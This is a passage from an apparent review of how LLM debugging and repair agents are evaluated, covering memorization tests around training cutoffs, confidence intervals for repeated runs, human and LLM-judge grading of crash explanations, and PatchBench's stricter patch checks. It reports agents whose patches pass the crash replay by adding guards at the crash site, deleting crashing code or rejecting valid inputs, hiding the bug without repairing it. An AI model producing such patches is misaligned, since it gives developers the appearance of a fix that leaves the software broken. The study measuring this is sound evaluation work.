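A model can't have memorized a fix written after its training data ended. If its patches resemble the developers' fixes as often for bugs fixed after that date as for earlier ones, the resemblance must come from something other than memorization.

Huang and colleagues built Live-kBench partly for this comparison. Every week their software collects new syzbot reports, with the kernel version, its configuration, the program that triggers the crash and, if there is one, the developers' fix. It rebuilds each kernel and keeps the bugs whose crashes it can reproduce. The first release covers bugs reported from April 2024 to December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's published training cutoff is January 2025, so 218 of the fixes came before it and 316 after.

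Each bug got ten attempts. An attempt counted as equivalent if the patch stopped the crash and an LLM judge found that it had the same structure and logic as the developers' patch. At least one attempt was equivalent for 33.0% of the older bugs and 26.3% of the newer ones. The "up to 25%" advantage that Huang and colleagues report is the relative difference between these two rates, which are about 7 percentage points apart.

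Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' patch on more than a quarter of the newer bugs, even though their fixes postdate its training data. If the newer and older bugs are equally hard, the model would have made roughly four fifths of its matches on the older bugs without any memory of the fix. The kernel figures come from a different model and a different test of similarity, so they can't simply be subtracted from Shen and colleagues' 25%, but they make it unlikely that all of that 25% is due to memory.

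The gap is also uncertain. The two percentages correspond to 72 of 218 bugs and 83 of 316, and a 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −1 to +15 percentage points. Other measurements also tend to be higher on older bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, produced equivalent patches in 13.3% of attempts on older bugs and 11.3% on newer ones. But these runs used the same bugs, so if the older ones are easier, every model will do better on them. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the two groups cover similar parts of the kernel and need patches of similar size.

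The design may understate memorization for older collections. Live-kBench's earliest fixes date from June 2024, so none had been public for more than about eight months when the training data ended. Many ARVO fixes had been online for years, which gave copies and discussion more time to spread.

Lee and colleagues ran a smaller test on SEC-bench with two older models, using 15 bugs from before each model's cutoff and 15 from after. GPT-4o patched 5 of the older bugs and 6 of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku patched 3 of the older and 2 of the newer. They found no significant difference, but the test was unlikely to detect one because it had so few bugs that each changed the rate by 6.7 points. Reliably detecting a gap the size of Live-kBench's would take about 700 bugs on each side.

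### Fresh, transplanted and rewritten bugs

Testing only on new bugs is the most direct way to avoid bugs a model may have seen in training, and Live-kBench's weekly collection makes this possible. But a very recent bug may not have a developers' fix yet, and then Live-kBench can check only whether the crash stops. The first release will also no longer be new to any model trained on data from 2026. Models tested in different months will have had different bugs to fix, unless someone reruns the earlier model.

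Another option is to write new bugs by hand. Security experts wrote 40 vulnerabilities into C projects for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated repair systems. Shen and colleagues considered that too expensive at a larger scale, so they disguised old bugs instead.

They began with ARVO bugs whose fix lies outside the crash stack. For each bug, they compared the call stack at the crash with the call stack when the program first reached the code that the developers later changed. They kept the bug only if the two stacks shared at most half of their combined functions, which favours bugs whose cause lies well away from the crash.

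Then they moved each bug into newer code. They reversed the developers' fix to create a change that puts the bug back, and their software searched the project's history for the newest version where that change could be applied. The program had to compile, the original input had to trigger the same sanitizer error, and the developers' fix had to stop it.

At that stage a memorized patch would still work, so the researchers also rewrote the code around the repair. One tool renamed variables, restructured loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted confusing code. Another made one further change, such as moving a condition into a new function. If the pjsip bug had qualified, `attr_val_len` might have a different name and the length comparison might be in a separate function, and the developers' patch would no longer apply. The researchers fixed by hand any code the tools broke. They then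 wrote a reference patch for each task and dropped tasks where the developers' change had not addressed the root cause.

On the finished tasks, the share of agent patches above the 0.75 threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Shen and colleagues had both disguised the code and chosen bugs with distant causes, for which an obvious fix is less likely, and either change could have contributed to the drop. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they were in a different place from the reference patch. Running the same agents on SEC-bench's own bugs, moved and rewritten but not selected for distant causes, would show how much of the drop comes from the disguise.

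Disguising the code also does more to prevent copying than recall. A model that has memorized the old fix's approach, such as rejecting oversized lengths, can still apply it under new variable names. It is debatable whether this counts as cheating, since experienced programmers also reuse ideas from fixes they remember.

### Eighty trials on eight bugs

About 29 of ChatDBG's 80 answers on C and C++ contained a root-cause fix, which is 36%. If the 80 trials were independent, like 80 tosses of the same coin, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval would give:

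```
0.3625 ± 1.96 × √(0.3625 × 0.6375 / 80) = 0.3625 ± 0.105
```

The true rate would then plausibly lie between 26% and 47%. But the trials were ten runs on each of eight bugs, and runs on the same bug tend to give the same result. If the model repairs YAML1 correctly once, it will probably do so again, so a second run on YAML1 adds less information than a run on a new bug.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping inflates the variance of an average:

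```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here m is the number of runs per bug, which is 10, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly runs on the same bug agree. At ρ = 0, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, while at ρ = 1, all ten runs end the same way and nine are redundant. Dividing 80 by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials, and the interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

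| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for the 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 26% to 47% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 29 | 19% to 54% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 12% to 61% |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 3% to 70% |

Calculating ρ requires the success count for each program, which Levin and colleagues don't list. It is probably well above zero, because root-cause fixes were more common for YAML1 and TIFF than for the other programs. If the model succeeded in eight of ten runs on each of those two, and the other 13 successes were spread evenly over the remaining six, ρ would be about 0.23. If it succeeded in all 20 runs on those two, ρ would be about 0.58. An interval of roughly 10% to 60% is therefore fairer than 26% to 47%, though still slightly too narrow, because the formula isn't reliable with only eight groups.

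More runs on the same eight bugs would barely help. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 16 independent trials. One run on each of 80 different bugs would be worth 80 trials, and would cost the same as ten runs on each of the eight if the price per run is the same. Repeated runs still show how dependable the assistant is on a given bug, which may matter more to a programmer who has only that bug to fix.

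A single run may be too imprecise to rank agents with similar success rates. Lee and colleagues ran SWE-agent with the model o3-mini five times and got an average success rate of 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. They present this as a sign that their figures are stable. In their comparison on 80 bugs, however, SWE-agent solved 33.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.2% with o3-mini, a gap only a third as large as that standard deviation. The same caution applies to Shen and colleagues' study, where the top two agents solved 126 and 124 of the 213 tasks and another run could easily reverse their order.

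Larger collections also contain groups of related bugs. Four projects supply 115 of the 200 bugs in Lee and colleagues' original set, and bugs from one project share a build system and coding habits. ARVO deliberately keeps multiple crashes fixed by the same commit, because different inputs reached the same mistake by different routes. When Sijwali and colleagues merged such duplicates among their 1,954 reproduced crashes, 1,746 distinct bugs remained. Counting every crash as a separate bug makes a study's confidence interval somewhat too narrow.

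A confidence interval doesn't correct for how the bugs were chosen. The formula is meant for a random sample from a larger population, but Levin and colleagues chose ChatDBG's eight programs, and most of the bugs are memory errors. An interval of 10% to 60% describes, at best, how the assistant would do on similar bugs.

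## Judging whether an explanation is correct

Researchers can't compile an explanation or run it on a crashing input, so they have to grade it against an account of the bug that experts already accept. Levin and colleagues, who credited ChatDBG with explaining nearly every C and C++ crash, published reference answers for the fixes but none for the explanations. Grading against a reference answer also assumes that a bug has one correct diagnosis. If two competent programmers blamed different code for the same failure, the grade would mostly measure which programmer the assistant agreed with.

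### Twelve programmers, the same 27 bugs

Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, tested this assumption by asking working programmers to each debug the same 27 real bugs from find and grep, two widely used C programs that search for files and for text. The researchers published the programmers' answers as a benchmark called DBGBench.

Eleven professional software engineers and one researcher completed the experiment. Böhme and colleagues had first tried it with students, but five of them produced only five patches in total in seven hours. They then invited 89 professionals with C experience, but most dropped out, some after learning that the work would take two or three days. Those who finished received $540 each.

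For each bug, a participant received a short bug report, the source code, the compiled program and a test that failed because of the bug. Participants were asked to identify the three to five regions of code needed to explain the error, explain in writing the root cause and how it leads to the failure, write a patch, and say how confident they were in each answer. On average, participants spent 32 minutes on a diagnosis and 16 on a patch.

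Only seven of the 27 bugs are crashes. Most of the others make the program give a wrong answer, like this one in find. The command `find tmp -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, but it listed a file that was exactly two days old. The minus sign means "less than", a plus sign means "more than", and a bare number means "exactly". To read the sign, find calls the function `get_comp_type`, which also moves the pointer to the text one character forward. Later, find calls the function again with the same pointer:

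```
first call:   text is "-2"   reads "-", moves on, answers "less than"
second call:  text is "2"    finds no sign, answers "exactly"
```

On average, 10 of the 12 participants gave essentially the same diagnosis. Those who disagreed with the majority were less confident, averaging 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the rest. For most bugs, more than three quarters of the participants independently named the same location as part of the explanation.

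Böhme and colleagues decided themselves which answers were essentially the same. One researcher made each judgement and another checked it, but the paper doesn't report how often the two disagreed. The bugs were also fairly easy to agree on, since each had a test that triggered it reliably, and both programs are single-threaded and under 20,000 lines long. Agreement might be lower for a race condition in the Linux kernel. For ordinary C bugs that a programmer can reproduce, though, the experiment is good evidence that a grader can treat a diagnosis as right or wrong.

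### The same diagnosis, a different patch

The participants submitted 290 patches. Of these, 282 (97%) passed the failing test, but only 182 (63%) passed a code review by two of the researchers, who rejected a patch only if they could give a reason. They had four kinds of reason for the 108 rejections:

| Reason for rejection | Patches | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 60 | The patch broke something that had worked before |
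| Incomplete fix | 22 | The same bug still appeared with other inputs |
| Treating the symptom | 19 | The patch hid the failure, for example by deleting the assertion that failed |
| Incorrect workaround | 7 | The patch changed something it should have left alone, such as a third-party library |

One incomplete patch for the find bug moved the pointer back to the sign only if the first call had returned "less than". This fixes `-mtime -2` and passes a test that runs only that command, but `-mtime +2` still fails. The programmer apparently understood that the pointer moves but handled only one of the two signs.

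About 15% of diagnoses differed from the consensus, while 37% of patches were wrong. Even if every unusual diagnosis led to a wrong patch, roughly a fifth of all patches were wrong despite a diagnosis that matched the consensus. The reasons for rejection fit this estimate. Only 19 patches were rejected for treating the symptom, which may mean the programmer misunderstood the cause. The 60 regressions mostly suggest that the programmer overlooked what else the code had to do.

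For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant found a correct fix that differed conceptually from the developers' fix. A null pointer, for example, could be repaired by initializing the memory or by adding a check. In ChatDBG's test on the parser cpp-peglib, however, a null check would have earned credit only for the proximate cause, so whether a null check counts as a full fix depends on the bug.

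Explanations and patches therefore need separate scores. An assistant may correctly describe the moving pointer in find and still propose the half-repair, and grading only the explanation would miss that error. A patch that differs from the developers' is also weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.

### Scoring by location

The easiest way to grade a diagnosis automatically is by location. The assistant names a file, function or line, and a script compares it with a list. In DBGBENCH, the list consists of the locations that at least half of the participants named independently, and a tool succeeds if it finds one of them (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017, *About DBGBENCH*, the benchmark's project page).

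Few researchers can pay twelve engineers to debug every bug, so most use the lines that the developers changed in their fix. DBGBench shows how rough a substitute this is. Only 200 of the 290 patches (69%) changed any statement that appears in the agreed diagnosis. The developers' own fix for the find bug changed no existing line at all. It added one line to save the pointer before the first call and another to restore it afterwards:

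```
+ const char *orig_timearg = timearg;
  ...
  if (get_comp_type(&timearg, &comp))
  ...
+ timearg = orig_timearg;
```

If the script compares functions instead of lines, it credits an assistant that blames the first call, because that call is in the same function as the added lines. It gives no credit to an assistant that names only `get_comp_type`, where the pointer moves, although the participants' diagnosis includes that function.

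Sijwali and colleagues built RootSink partly to provide a better list. It has 3,341 records from 354 projects, and they reproduced the crashes in 1,954 of them. For these, they tried to find out which part of the developers' fix mattered. Their software rebuilds the vulnerable version and confirms that it still crashes. It then applies one block of the fix at a time, starting with the smallest, and after each one rebuilds the program and replays the crashing input. The first block that stops the crash on its own marks what they call a tested repair site. In pjsip, this picked out the repaired length check from the patch's eight blocks.

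The procedure found a site for 1,275 of the reproduced crashes. It found none for bugs that need two changes, because neither change stops the crash alone. In 749 of the successes, the fix had only one block of code, so the test confirmed that the fix works but there were no other blocks to compare. A block can also stop the crash by guarding against the symptom. Of the 1,162 sites in a known function, 234 are within five lines of the crash, where such a guard would typically be.

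Two co-authors who had not helped build the dataset checked the recorded sites in a sample of 150 records from an earlier version of RootSink. They saw the crash report, the developers' fix and the recorded sites, but not how the software had found each site. They labeled each site as the defect, a valid place for a repair, the crash site or unrelated, or said that they couldn't tell.

One rater identified 68% of the 53 tested repair sites as the defect, and the other identified 92%. They agreed about the site in 75% of the records. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.70. Both raters were graduate students and neither was a security specialist, although one had spent a year researching secure code generation. They could see the fix, which contains every tested site, so they may have leaned towards judging those sites correct.

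The raters confirmed the other kinds of site much less often. When a program used memory it had already released, the earlier version of RootSink often recorded the release site as the root cause. The raters judged only 8% and 14% of these sites to be the defect. After Sijwali and colleagues weighted each kind of site by how common it was in that version, the raters' overall confirmation rates for its recorded root causes were 37% and 51%. Later versions use the tested repair site wherever there is one, which should help, but the audit covers only the earlier version.

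If only 68% to 92% of the reference sites are the real defect, an assistant that always named the real defect would still lose location credit on the rest. Two careful references can also disagree. PatchBench has its own hand-written root-cause patches, and RootSink includes tested repair sites for 22 of the same fixes. Only 8 of the 22 are in or near a function that PatchBench's patch edits, and another 8 are in files the patch does not change.

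Location scores also need a baseline, since a crash report already names a location. An assistant that always blamed the crashing function would be right for 37% of the 208 tested sites that RootSink reserves for final testing, without having diagnosed anything. However, in half of RootSink's reproduced crashes, the developers' fix does not touch the file where the program crashed, and in 21% of the ARVO crashes, it touches no file on the crash stack.

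In *KernelDiag*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of the same name on 279 Linux kernel crashes, using the language model DeepSeek-V3. The tool uses several agents to diagnose each crash from the crash report, the logs and the system calls that triggered it, then ranks up to ten functions by how likely each is to contain the fault. To separate the easy cases from the hard ones, the researchers checked whether the material given to the tool already named the function that the developers had fixed.

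| Crashes | Right function ranked first | Right function among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Function named in the material (164) | 53.1% | 95.1% |
| Function not named (115) | 5.2% | 34.8% |
| All (279) | 33.3% | 70.3% |

KernelDiag's success rate ranges from 5% to 95%, depending on which crashes are counted and how far down its ranked list of functions a developer is willing to read. The two older tools in the comparison never ranked the right function first when the material didn't name it.

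A debugging assistant can find the right location and still give the wrong explanation. In *Holmes*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a diagnostic system on 73 crashes of the iPhone version of WeChat, a messaging app written in C, C++, Objective-C and Swift. Two senior developers had labelled each crash beforehand, marking the place that caused it rather than the place that was patched, which avoids the problem DBGBench exposed. The system identified the right function in 87.6% of cases but the right root cause in only 65.7%.

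The gap would probably have been wider if that study had defined "root cause" more strictly. It uses 20 labels for root causes, such as null pointer dereference, buffer overflow or division by zero. Several of these describe what went wrong at the crash, so they are proximate causes in the sense used for ChatDBG's fixes. An assistant can match the label by answering "null pointer dereference" without explaining why the pointer was null.

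### People as graders

A person can check for that missing step if the criteria include it. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* counted an explanation of a null pointer error as complete only if it gave the reason the object was null, for instance that a start-up routine never initialized it. The crashes came from eight Java projects, including Hadoop and Hive. The rates would probably be lower for C and C++, because Java reports an invalid access where it happens and doesn't let a stray write corrupt unrelated memory.

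Two of the researchers graded three reports for each of 100 crashes: the developers' original, one written by GPT-4o mini from a single prompt, and one written by an agent that could look up more code. They agreed on the grading levels using 50 of the reports, then graded the other 250 separately, with a kappa of 0.96. They found a complete root cause in 30% of the developers' reports, a smaller share than for either tool. The graders had built both tools, and they could presumably tell the model's reports from the developers' because only the model's follow a fixed structure.

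*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* includes four measurements of the two tools, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the rule:

| What earned credit | Who graded | Crashes | Single prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the method that crashed | Two researchers | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Giving the complete root cause | Two researchers | 100 | 46% | 58% |
| Naming a method the developers changed | A script | 492 | 40% | 43% |
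| Giving the complete root cause | An LLM judge | 492 | 34% | 35% |

The choice of grading rule changes the comparison between the tools as well as their scores. Letting the model explore the code produced 12 additional complete explanations per hundred crashes when the researchers graded them, but fewer than one when the LLM judge did.

Wang and colleagues had three people who were not authors, each with more than three years of experience in kernel testing, grade KernelDiag's explanations from 1 to 5. They graded whether each explanation agreed with the developers' patch, whether it would help someone fix the bug, and whether it explained clearly how the cause led to the crash. The reference was the comment that the developers had attached to their patch. All three graded the same 60 crashes and split the other 219 among them. On the shared crashes, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure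 like kappa that allows for more than two graders and for near misses on a scale, was between 0.75 and 0.84.

When KernelDiag had ranked the right function first, the graders gave its explanations an average of 4.8 for agreement with the patch and nearly 5 for usefulness. They did not grade the two rival tools' explanations, so the only evidence that KernelDiag explains crashes better comes from an LLM judge.

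Comparing an explanation with the developers' patch comment can leave it unclear whether the explanation is correct. In one of the paper's examples, the kernel crashes after mounting a damaged disk image. According to the developers' comment, damaged data at the start of the disk could set a flag that made the kernel skip some of its sanity checks. KernelDiag identified the same function as the source of the bug, but its explanation was that the kernel detected a bad checksum and mounted the disk anyway, with no mention of the flag. Wang and colleagues present this as a good explanation, and it does lead a developer to the right function and away from the crash site. But a developer who followed it might tighten the checksum handling and leave the flag as it was. The explanation would pass if graded on whether it identifies the right function, but might fail if graded on whether it describes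 the right mechanism.

Two engineers disagreed over much the same question in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026). In that study, agents proposed three explanations for each of 12 past incidents in software for driverless mining trucks. The engineers, both from the team responsible for the software, compared the explanations with the known fix and graded them from 1 to 5. A 4 meant that the explanation named the right defect, so a fix would be made in the right place, even if it described the mechanism incompletely. A 3 meant that it named the right subsystem or a contributing factor but not the defect.

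One engineer gave at least one explanation a 4 or better in 9 of the 12 incidents, and the other did so in 4. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.33. The stricter engineer never accepted an explanation that the other had rejected, so they seem to have ranked the explanations similarly but applied different standards for accepting them. With a threshold of 4, the agents' success rate is 75% or 33% depending on the engineer, and the study gives no basis for choosing between the two rates.

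This result is compatible with DBGBench, where 10 out of 12 programmers agreed, because the tasks were different. Böhme and colleagues' participants each diagnosed a small, reproducible bug themselves, and the researchers then merged the answers that were essentially the same. Seegers and colleagues' engineers had to decide whether someone else's partly correct answer was correct enough. Experts can agree on what caused a bug and still disagree on how much of the cause an explanation may leave out. The truck incidents were probably harder too, because the agents had only a recording of the vehicle's data and could not rerun the failure.

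The engineers' grades also didn't match the location scores well. In three incidents, the agents named a file or module that the fix changed, but neither engineer accepted any of the explanations because the mechanism was wrong. In another, both engineers accepted the first explanation although it matched none of the 17 files in the fix. Across all 12 incidents, the two methods gave similar totals, with 10 successes by file and 9 by the more generous engineer, but the successes were not all in the same incidents.

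### Language models as graders

Grading by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge. The judge receives the explanation, a reference and a set of criteria, and returns a grade. LLM judges also grade patches, but unlike an explanation, a patch can also be tested by running the code.

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, which can be misleading when most of the explanations are good. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) translated 12 Java bugs into Python by hand so that a model would be less likely to remember the fixes. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, graded 24 explanations that GPT-5 mini had written for eight of these bugs. They marked each explanation as a pass or a fail on several questions, and three language models did the same.

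| Question | Judges matched people | People passed | Judges passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it identify the problem? | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| Is the chain from cause to failure clear? | 74% | 78% | 93% |
| Does it tell a developer what to do next? | 88% | 90% | 96% |

On these three questions, a program that answered "pass" every time would have matched the human grades 91%, 78% and 90% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did on each. The results therefore don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable substitute for people here.

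The question about the causal chain is the closest to what a debugging assistant has to get right, and there the agreement is no better than chance. If people pass 78.1% of the time and the judges pass 93.4% of the time, and neither pays any attention to the explanation, they will still agree whenever both happen to pass or both happen to fail:

```
both pass:         0.781 × 0.934 = 0.729
both fail:         0.219 × 0.066 = 0.014
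chance agreement:                  0.744
observed agreement:                0.743
```

Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could have. It is therefore about zero here, and it stays close to zero if each of the three judges is treated separately.

The explanations are part of the reason. The published figures imply that at least half of the participants passed each of the 24 explanations on each of these questions. The study contains no explanation that most participants thought was wrong, so it can't show whether a judge would catch one. A fair test needs a good number of wrong explanations, preferably well-written ones.

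The judges' grades were somewhat informative. Porbeck and colleagues also gave the explanations to a model that had to repair the bug, and grouped the attempts by the explanation's total score on six criteria, four of them graded by a judge. In the largest set of runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of repairs passed the previously failing test when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter and 50% with no explanation. Some of this difference may come from the bugs, since easy bugs should lead to both better explanations and better repairs. But poor explanations seem to have been worse than none, which is a good reason to grade them.

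KernelDiag's study does include many wrong explanations, because the tool often ranked the wrong function first and then explained the crash around it. Wang and colleagues report the average grades for the 93 crashes where the right function came first and for the 196 where it came among the first ten. Subtracting one group from the other gives the averages for the 103 crashes where the right function was ranked between second and tenth, so that the explanation was about the wrong one:

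| Agreement with the developers' patch, from 1 to 5 | Right function explained | Wrong function explained |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Wang and colleagues note that the judge gave lower grades than people, and suggest that it stuck too closely to the wording of the patch comment. The judge did grade good explanations lower than people did, but it graded wrong ones higher. People's grades for good and bad explanations were 2.8 points apart, while the judge's were only 0.9 apart. A judge like this can still show which of two tools is better on average over hundreds of crashes, but its grade for a single explanation is much less informative.

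The judge's clarity grades were a worse guide to correctness. For how clearly the explanation showed the way the cause led to the crash, the judge gave an average of 4.28 when the first-ranked function was right and 4.18 when it was wrong, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A language model can write a coherent explanation that blames the wrong function, so any score that mixes clarity with correctness will reward clear but wrong explanations.

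A judge can also be too strict. In the study of Java crash reports, the researchers found a complete root cause in 58% of the agent's reports on a random sample of 100 crashes, balanced by category, but the LLM judge found one in only 35% over all 492. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 23 points, so the judge was probably stricter about what counts as complete. The researchers report good agreement between the judge and their own grades, with a kappa of 0.77, but that single figure also covers easier questions, such as whether the report names the method that crashed.

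Using several language models as judges does not necessarily settle a disagreement between human graders. Seegers and colleagues had two models grade the truck explanations with the engineers' criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted an explanation in 5 incidents, close to the stricter engineer's 4, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted one in the same 9 incidents as the more generous engineer. Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the explanations, and language models tend to favour their own output. Although it agreed with the more generous engineer about which incidents were solved, it gave the same grade to only 28% of the individual items.

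Judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a study of tools that search code for vulnerabilities, the judge only had to decide whether a reported finding matched the known evidence for a vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security graded 50 findings without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two, the judge had rejected a genuine match. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake.

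Grading an explanation is harder than matching a finding to a known vulnerability, but a grader can break the explanation into questions about as simple as that match. Böhme and colleagues suggest a similar approach for DBGBench, checking whether a tool's diagnosis contains the relevant variable values, function calls, events and cause-and-effect links from the engineers' diagnosis. For the pjsip crash, a grader might ask whether the explanation says that the copy reads past the end of the message, whether it traces the length back to the decoder's check, and whether it says that the check leaves out the four-byte header. An assistant that stopped at the crash site would get one yes and two noes. Two graders could still disagree about how many yeses make an explanation correct, but a reader could see which points each had accepted.

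## Judging whether a patch repairs the bug

The usual test of a patch is to replay the crashing input. This is easy to run and needs no human judgement, but it covers only one input. Shen and colleagues examined how much the test misses, using a bug in mruby, a small Ruby interpreter, as their main example.

### A type check that hides a compiler bug

mruby runs a Ruby program in two steps. A compiler translates the program into bytecode, a compact list of instructions, and a virtual machine then executes the bytecode. Both parts must follow the same rule for passing arguments to a method. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered storage slot. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine looks at the number of arguments to decide whether to unpack an array.

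The bug, CVE-2022-1276, is a wrong number in the compiler. It shows itself when a program assigns a new value to part of a string, which mruby treats as a method call. The new value takes up one argument slot and any keyword arguments take up another, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One line of the compiler sets this limit correctly, but a later line compares with 14:

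```
ordinary arguments    13
keyword arguments      1 slot
assigned value         1 slot
total                 15

compiler:         13 is less than 14, so it leaves the arguments in separate registers
virtual machine:  there are 15 arguments, so it reads them out of an array
```

The virtual machine then treats an ordinary value as the address of an array, and AddressSanitizer stops the program at the invalid read. The compiler has finished by then, so the crash stack doesn't show where the mistake was made.

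In Shen and colleagues' example, the developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent left the compiler unchanged and added a check at the crash site, so that the virtual machine unpacks the first argument only if it is an array. The known input no longer crashes, and the patch passes the replay test.

However, the compiler still generates the wrong bytecode. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent guarded only one, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. Other programs now fail without crashing. If the first argument is an array, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it held the whole argument list, so the method computes its result from the wrong values.

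Agents often edit code near the crash. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed the replay test on 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed code not on the stack, but Codex still changed a function on the stack and passed the test in 64% of these. Some of those patches may be correct, since a bug can have more than one good repair, but the replay test doesn't show which ones.

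### How PatchBench checks a patch

A stricter test needs more inputs and a standard for what the repaired program should do with them. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues generate the inputs with fuzzers and use each task's reference patch as the standard. They don't use the vulnerable program because a correct repair may change the program's behaviour. The repaired mruby, for example, gives the right result for calls that the old version silently got wrong.

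The fuzzing takes 20 minutes per task. For the first ten, a directed fuzzer starts from the known crashing input, follows its path through the program up to a certain branch, and then goes a different way. The resulting inputs stay close to the bug and include a median of 33 new crashing ones per task. For the other ten minutes, the project's usual fuzzer explores more widely and adds a median of 4. The software then runs every input on two versions of the program and sorts the results:

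| Vulnerable program | Reference-patched program | What the input tests |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the reported error | No error | Whether the patch removes the bug |
| No error | No error | Whether the patch preserves normal behaviour |

The security check runs all the crashing inputs on the agent's patched version of the program, and the patch fails if any of them triggers a sanitizer error. The program may either reject an input or process it safely.

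Three more checks cover behaviour. The agent's version must process the harmless inputs without sanitizer errors, produce the same output for them as the reference-patched version, and pass every unit test that the reference-patched version passes. To compare outputs, Shen and colleagues modified the small programs that pass fuzzer inputs to each library so that they record the resulting decoded values, parsed objects or files. They run the reference-patched version three times and ignore any input whose output varies.

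The crudest of the three pjsip patches rejects every message with an unknown attribute. It would pass the replay test and the security check, but it would fail the output check if the harmless inputs included a well-formed message with such an attribute.

A task qualifies if it has at least one harmless input with a comparable output and at least one unit test that the reference-patched version passes, so for some tasks the checks may cover little of the program's behaviour.

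They could also reject a good patch. Suppose the reference patch for ChatDBG's YAML1 bug limited nesting to 1,000 levels and an agent's patch limited it to 500. A file with 700 levels that had never crashed the parser would produce different output under the two patches, so the agent's patch would fail even though both limits might be reasonable.

### Eleven agents under the stricter checks

Shen and colleagues ran 11 agents on PatchBench's 213 tasks. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of the tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%, so judging patches only by replaying the crash overstates the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The table shows six of the agents. OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with different models, and RoboDuck is a system that the security company Theori built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

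| Agent and model | Original crash stops | All crashing inputs stop | Passes every check | Share of working replays that pass every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 58% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 57% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 44% |
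| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 64% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 55% |

The stricter checks also change the ranking. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth on the replay test but eighth when patches must pass every check. OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash stops far fewer crashes than it does with GPT-5 but solves slightly more tasks.

RoboDuck does better in the last column, which divides the tasks solved by the crashes stopped. It solves the fewest tasks, but when one of its patches stops the crash, that patch is about as likely to be right as one from Codex. This may be partly because RoboDuck succeeds mainly on easier bugs. It can also end a run without a patch when the model isn't confident. A programmer who reviews every proposed patch might value that caution, but those runs count as failures in a success rate over all tasks.

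Codex stopped the original crash in 207 tasks, and 126 of those patches passed every check. Of the other 81, 33 failed on another crashing input, and 48 stopped the crash on every crashing input but failed a behaviour check. Across all 11 agents, the pass rate was 95.7% on the check for new sanitizer errors, 79.9% on the unit tests and 75.5% on the output comparison.

These behaviour scores mean little by themselves. A patch that changed nothing would always pass the check for new sanitizer errors, because the harmless inputs don't crash the vulnerable program either. RoboDuck passed all the behaviour checks in 51.6% of the tasks but stopped the crash in 46.5%.

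### Four ways to stop a crash without repairing the bug

Shen and colleagues found four recurring mistakes in the patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. The most common was a guard near the crash site, like the one in mruby. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures of this kind, 47 of Claude Code's 87, and 39 of the 72 from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one array just before the program overflowed it, but other crashing inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays. Only 33 of Codex's patches failed on another crashing input, so at least 8 of its 41 guards must have passed all those inputs and failed the check on the program's behaviour.

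In other cases the agent stopped every known crash by changing code downstream of the mistake, but this also changed the program's results. A loop in assimp, a library that reads 3D models, skipped a face without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces the function returned.

Some agents deleted the code that crashed. Deleting it can be right, for instance when a program frees the same memory twice. But in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, the agent Buttercup removed the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Less often, an agent added an overly broad condition that rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones.

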